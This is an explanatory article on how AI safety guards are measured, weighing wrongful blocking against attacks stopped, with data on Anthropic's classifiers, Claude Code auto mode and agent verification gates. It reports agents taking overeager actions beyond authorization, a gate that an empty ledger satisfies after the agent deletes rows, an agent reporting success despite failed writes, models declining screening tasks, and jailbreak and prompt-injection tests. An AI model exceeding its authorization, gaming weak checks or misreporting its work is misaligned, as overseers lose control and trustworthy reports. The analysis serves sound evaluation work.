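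Results from AgentDyn, one of these suites, show that the average can also mislead with real data. On its daily-life tasks, the Qwen3 agent completed 61.0% of tasks without a guard, and 47.1% of attacks succeeded. With the MetaPermit guard, it completed 14.8%, and no attack succeeded. The average of the percentage of attacks stopped and the percentage of tasks completed rose from 57.0% to 57.4%, even though the agent completed about three quarters fewer tasks.

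Even when a benchmark scores security and usability together, a deny-all guard gets some points if some tasks are already complete at the start. The five AgentDojo banking tasks that start out complete would count as both secure and usable under such a guard. Running a deny-all guard on the same benchmark shows how many points a guard can get this way.

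## What deployed guards and case reports show

Benchmarks measure over-blocking on tasks that researchers chose, but a developer whose guard is in use can measure it on real customer requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such figures for two guards.

One deployed guard is a set of *constitutional classifiers*, models that screen conversations with Claude and block harmful content such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that Claude generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The other is *auto mode* in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier permits or denies the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

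The early figures for the conversation classifiers come from an Anthropic announcement and the research paper behind it, both titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* covers a later version. For auto mode, the table combines Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* with an independent test from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

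| Guard | What it judged | Share denied | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, 2025 | 5,000 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers | Anthropic |
| Classifiers, 2025 | chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark | 1.50% | Anthropic |
| Classifiers, 2025 | chemistry questions from GPQA, a PhD-level benchmark | 26.05% | Anthropic |
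| Classifiers, later version | harmless queries in one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | harmless actions among 10,000 from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 111 safe actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | Ji and colleagues |

### A prototype that nobody broke

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a *universal jailbreak*, a single way around the safeguards that would get Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype of the classifiers, and none succeeded.

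The prototype guard had zero failures in the contest, but Anthropic reported that it refused too many harmless queries and might not have been practical to deploy. The contest could not reveal this fault because it used only forbidden questions.

Anthropic then built a version that refused less and tested it separately on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded; with them, 4.4% did. The run without the classifiers is the guard-off control. In a week-long public demo in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

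### What a low average leaves out

The 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the classifiers did not increase refusals of harmless requests. A symmetrical 95% interval around 0.38 that includes zero must also extend to at least 0.76, so the data are also consistent with a rise twice as large as the one measured.

Anthropic describes the later version's 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries as an 87% drop. The comparison is loose, because the older figure is an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations with a different model. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it decided which queries were harmless. Even at 0.05%, wrongful refusals outnumber correct ones if fewer than one query in 2,000 is forbidden.

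An average refusal rate also hides differences between groups of users. If 1% of all queries were as specialised as the GPQA chemistry questions, the 2025 classifiers' refusals of them would add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate. Chemists could have a quarter of their hardest questions refused while most other users noticed nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on such questions at the same level of robustness, and attributes the high rate mainly to the classifiers' limited ability.

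### Refusals that drop out of the calculation

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of three Claude models as screeners of biological sequences, some of which were toxins. A model could allow, flag or refuse a sequence, or decline to take part in the assessment. The results depend on whether declining counts as a denial.

| Model | Toxins denied, non-answers left out | Toxins denied, non-answers counted | Harmless sequences denied, non-answers left out | Harmless sequences denied, non-answers counted |
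|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4% | 83.2% | 0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.1% | 83.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

Sonnet 5's record on harmless sequences is either perfect or very poor for a working laboratory, depending on how missing answers are counted. If an order stops whenever the model gives no answer, the 37.6% figure applies. If a person reviews those orders instead, the review only delays them. Haiku 4.5's record on harmless sequences is almost perfect under either method, but only because it behaved like an allow-all guard and caught no toxins.

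### How auto mode gets to 0.4%

Many of the coding agent's actions never reach the auto mode classifier. Claude Code automatically allows it to read files and to edit files inside the project folder. Other actions, such as shell commands, go through a fast check that leans towards blocking. A slower check then reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
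|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so its margin of error runs from about 9% to 30%. The examples were all actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

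Anthropic also tried a classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest overeager actions of all the designs, so it would have looked like the best choice in a test that included only dangerous actions. But it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

After a wrongful denial, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it receives the reason and can look for another way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead, so a cluster of wrongful denials can end a long job.

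### The same guard on ambiguous tasks

Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system with similar jobs that the user had no authority to cancel. The agent attempted 253 changes. A language model labelled each change safe or unsafe using a fixed list of authorised targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions counted | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions blocked | Youden's J |
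|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | −0.01 |
| Changes the classifier checked | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 27 of 91 (29.7%) | −0.02 |

Auto mode blocked safe and unsafe changes at almost the same rate, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance. It blocked safe actions more often in high-impact settings, such as production systems (16 of 46), than elsewhere (6 of 65).

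The two rows differ because 93 changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. The classifier could not block the 42 safe edits, so counting them lowers the over-blocking rate from 31.9% to 19.8%. Anthropic did not say whether its 10,000 employee actions include any that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate for actions the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. An ordinary developer would meet far fewer such borderline requests. But the gap between 0.4% and 19.8% is large enough that a company with unusual work should measure auto mode on its own requests.

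### Tests with only dangerous actions

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. The main evidence in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is a study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones.

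After Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new rate of harmless commands blocked with this result, and the earlier 0.4% may no longer apply because the classifier has changed. Without that rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the gain came from distinguishing harmful commands more accurately and how much came from blocking more commands of every kind. Antivirus laboratories address this problem by separately testing for false alarms on harmless files.

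The announcement also cites a figure from Gusto, a customer, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks. A count of denials can't show that, because if auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions would contain a denial even if no agent tried anything dangerous.

Another result has to be compared with a run without the guard. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested 72 scenarios in which hostile text tries to take over a coding agent, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the lack of successful attacks is almost entirely due to the models. A guard's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6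 Sol, tested in Codex, the company's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

### Users who work around the guard

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. This holds up every such action, legitimate or not, until someone approves it. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these prompts, and many have found ways to avoid them:

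- 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.
- 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without asking.

The paid testers in the study caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Axelsson had predicted much the same for people who watch an alarm that is usually false.

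These figures come from the company that was promoting auto mode as the alternative. They also concern prompts that delay an action, and users may react differently to a guard that denies it outright. Some users may skip the prompts only in isolated test systems, where little can go wrong. Even so, the figures are evidence that users may switch off a guard that interrupts legitimate work too often.

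### An empty ledger balances

The opposite fault is a check that accepts everything in some situation its author overlooked. Published cases come from people who were looking for such faults or had just been harmed by one, so the cases show how the faults arise but not how common they are.

*Bounded Loops* describes a catalogue of 69 automated agent tasks, each with a gate that decides whether the agent's work is finished. The developers tested most of these gates with deliberately damaged work and found 47 defects in code that had already passed review and shipped. They attribute all 47 to checks that missing content could satisfy, but their own count includes several kinds of failure. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 cases the gate rejected the work but reported that it could not reach a result, and in two it rejected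 correct work.

In one task, the agent had to repair a set of accounts. The gate accepted the ledger if total debits equalled total credits and every transaction had a category. Suppose the ledger starts with debits of $100 and $50 and one credit entered as $100 instead of $150. The table compares the original gate with two possible repairs.

| What the agent does | Original gate | Gate that also requires at least one transaction | Gate that also requires every original transaction |
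|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| corrects the credit to $150 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| deletes the $50 debit | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) | rejects |
| deletes all transactions | accepts (wrong) | rejects | rejects |

An empty ledger passes the original gate because zero equals zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions. The developers fixed the gate by giving it a list of the original transactions and requiring all of them to be present. A clean control could not have exposed the fault, because all three gates accept the correct repair of the ledger. Exposing it required a test case in which the agent breaks the rule by deleting rows.

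Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from a list of known law reports, then checked every citation that matched. When the developers tested it with an invented case from a report not on the list, the gate found no citations to check and accepted the document, so it missed the kind of invention that would have been easiest to recognise.

The developers also searched their own 2,811 software tests and found 14 that could pass without checking anything. When they removed all of the system's tools to confirm this, three security tests still passed, including one that requires that no tool accept a file path, which is trivially true when there are no tools. One of the 14 was written by someone who had spent that day repairing the same fault elsewhere.

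### A zero that did not last

After the repairs, the gates in *Bounded Loops* accepted none of 171 damaged files, but this result is less impressive because the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs. Every test emptied a file or replaced all its content. The developers then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its substance, for example by keeping all of a contract's headings and deleting the text beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23%) and rejected none of 35 correct files.

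The developers first counted 21 wrong acceptances out of 67 in the new test, but on review they found that seven of the "damaged" files still met their task's requirement. One task, for example, required that no test contain a fixed waiting time, and deleting the content had also deleted the waiting times. Counting those seven as failures would have led the developers to make correct gates too strict.

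The same project ran into something close to a deny-all guard by accident. In a comparison of four coding agents, three finished every task at the first attempt, while the fourth failed every task after using all its attempts. The fourth agent's permission system was denying every attempt to write a file, because it could not ask for approval when running unattended. The agent also saved files in its own folder, which the gate did not check, and it reported success each time. The developers discovered the problem only when they ran the agent by hand, shortly before they would have published a false result about another company's product.

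### Deny clauses that apply to nobody

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies guards that must refuse every request on a fixed deny list. People usually write such a list from a policy's description. In this study, three Claude models wrote 113 deny clauses from the descriptions of five public access policies. A program then checked each clause against every possible request and rejected any clause that denied a request the policy grants.

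Twelve clauses passed this check because they covered no request. One policy, for example, restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. A clause like this never denies anything, so clean controls can't detect it. Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also require each clause to cover at least one request.

Such a clause isn't always a mistake, since the one about registered receivers would start to work if a receiver registered. But a clause that uses the wrong name for an action will never work. To test this, the researchers wrote six clauses with the informal names in the descriptions, such as "create" where the system accepts only two longer names for creating work orders. All six covered nothing and still passed the first check.

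Clauses that denied too much were far more common. Of 109 clauses based on an explicit restriction, 63 denied requests that the policy grants. One description allows only the sales department to view invoices, but a separate rule lets auditors read them, so a clause based on that restriction alone denies the auditors access. If a company had deployed the clauses unchecked, each model's list would have denied between 16% and 78% of the requests granted by the two policies that contain such restrictions. No company had deployed them, so the percentages show what can go wrong when someone turns a description into rules, not what happens in working systems.

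The choice of requests matters if a tester can check only a sample. Sarghaleh and Hazrati calculate that a random sample of 1,000 from one policy's 600,000 possible requests would miss a clause that wrongly denies 400 of them about half the time. The policy grants only 32,961 of the 600,000, so a tester who samples only from those needs about 250 clean controls for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

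### Missing attestations and missing guards

Cosign is a tool that checks signed statements about software, called *attestations*. A company might refuse to install a program without a signed security scan report. Hill describes a flaw in cosign (CVE-2022-35929). When a user asked for one type of attestation, cosign could report success even if none of that type existed, as long as another attestation had a valid signature. A program with no scan report could therefore pass the check if it had a signed record of who built it.

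The flaw appeared only when the attestation had a valid signature but the wrong type. A test that also lacked a valid signature would have hidden it, so the tester needed a case where the wrong type was the only fault. Hill points out that whoever supplies the software also decides which attestations to leave out, so an attacker could have created this situation on purpose.

Test tools can have similar defaults. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, can check whether a guard flagged a request. According to Promptfoo's *Guardrails*, a response with no guard data counts as "not flagged". The table shows how this default affects tests that expect a guard to flag attacks but not harmless requests.

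| State of the guard | Test with a harmless request | Test with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | passes | passes |
| Flags everything | fails | passes |
| Not running, so no data | passes | fails |

A test suite of only harmless requests would pass even with no guard running. Promptfoo warns users about this and advises them to inspect the recorded responses before relying on the check.

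An optional setting for simulated attacks creates the opposite risk, because it lets any flagged response pass the entire test, even if another check finds the response unsafe. This is right for a guard that blocks what it flags. But some guards only record a warning and still deliver the response. If such a guard flagged everything, it would pass every simulated attack test without stopping any attacks.
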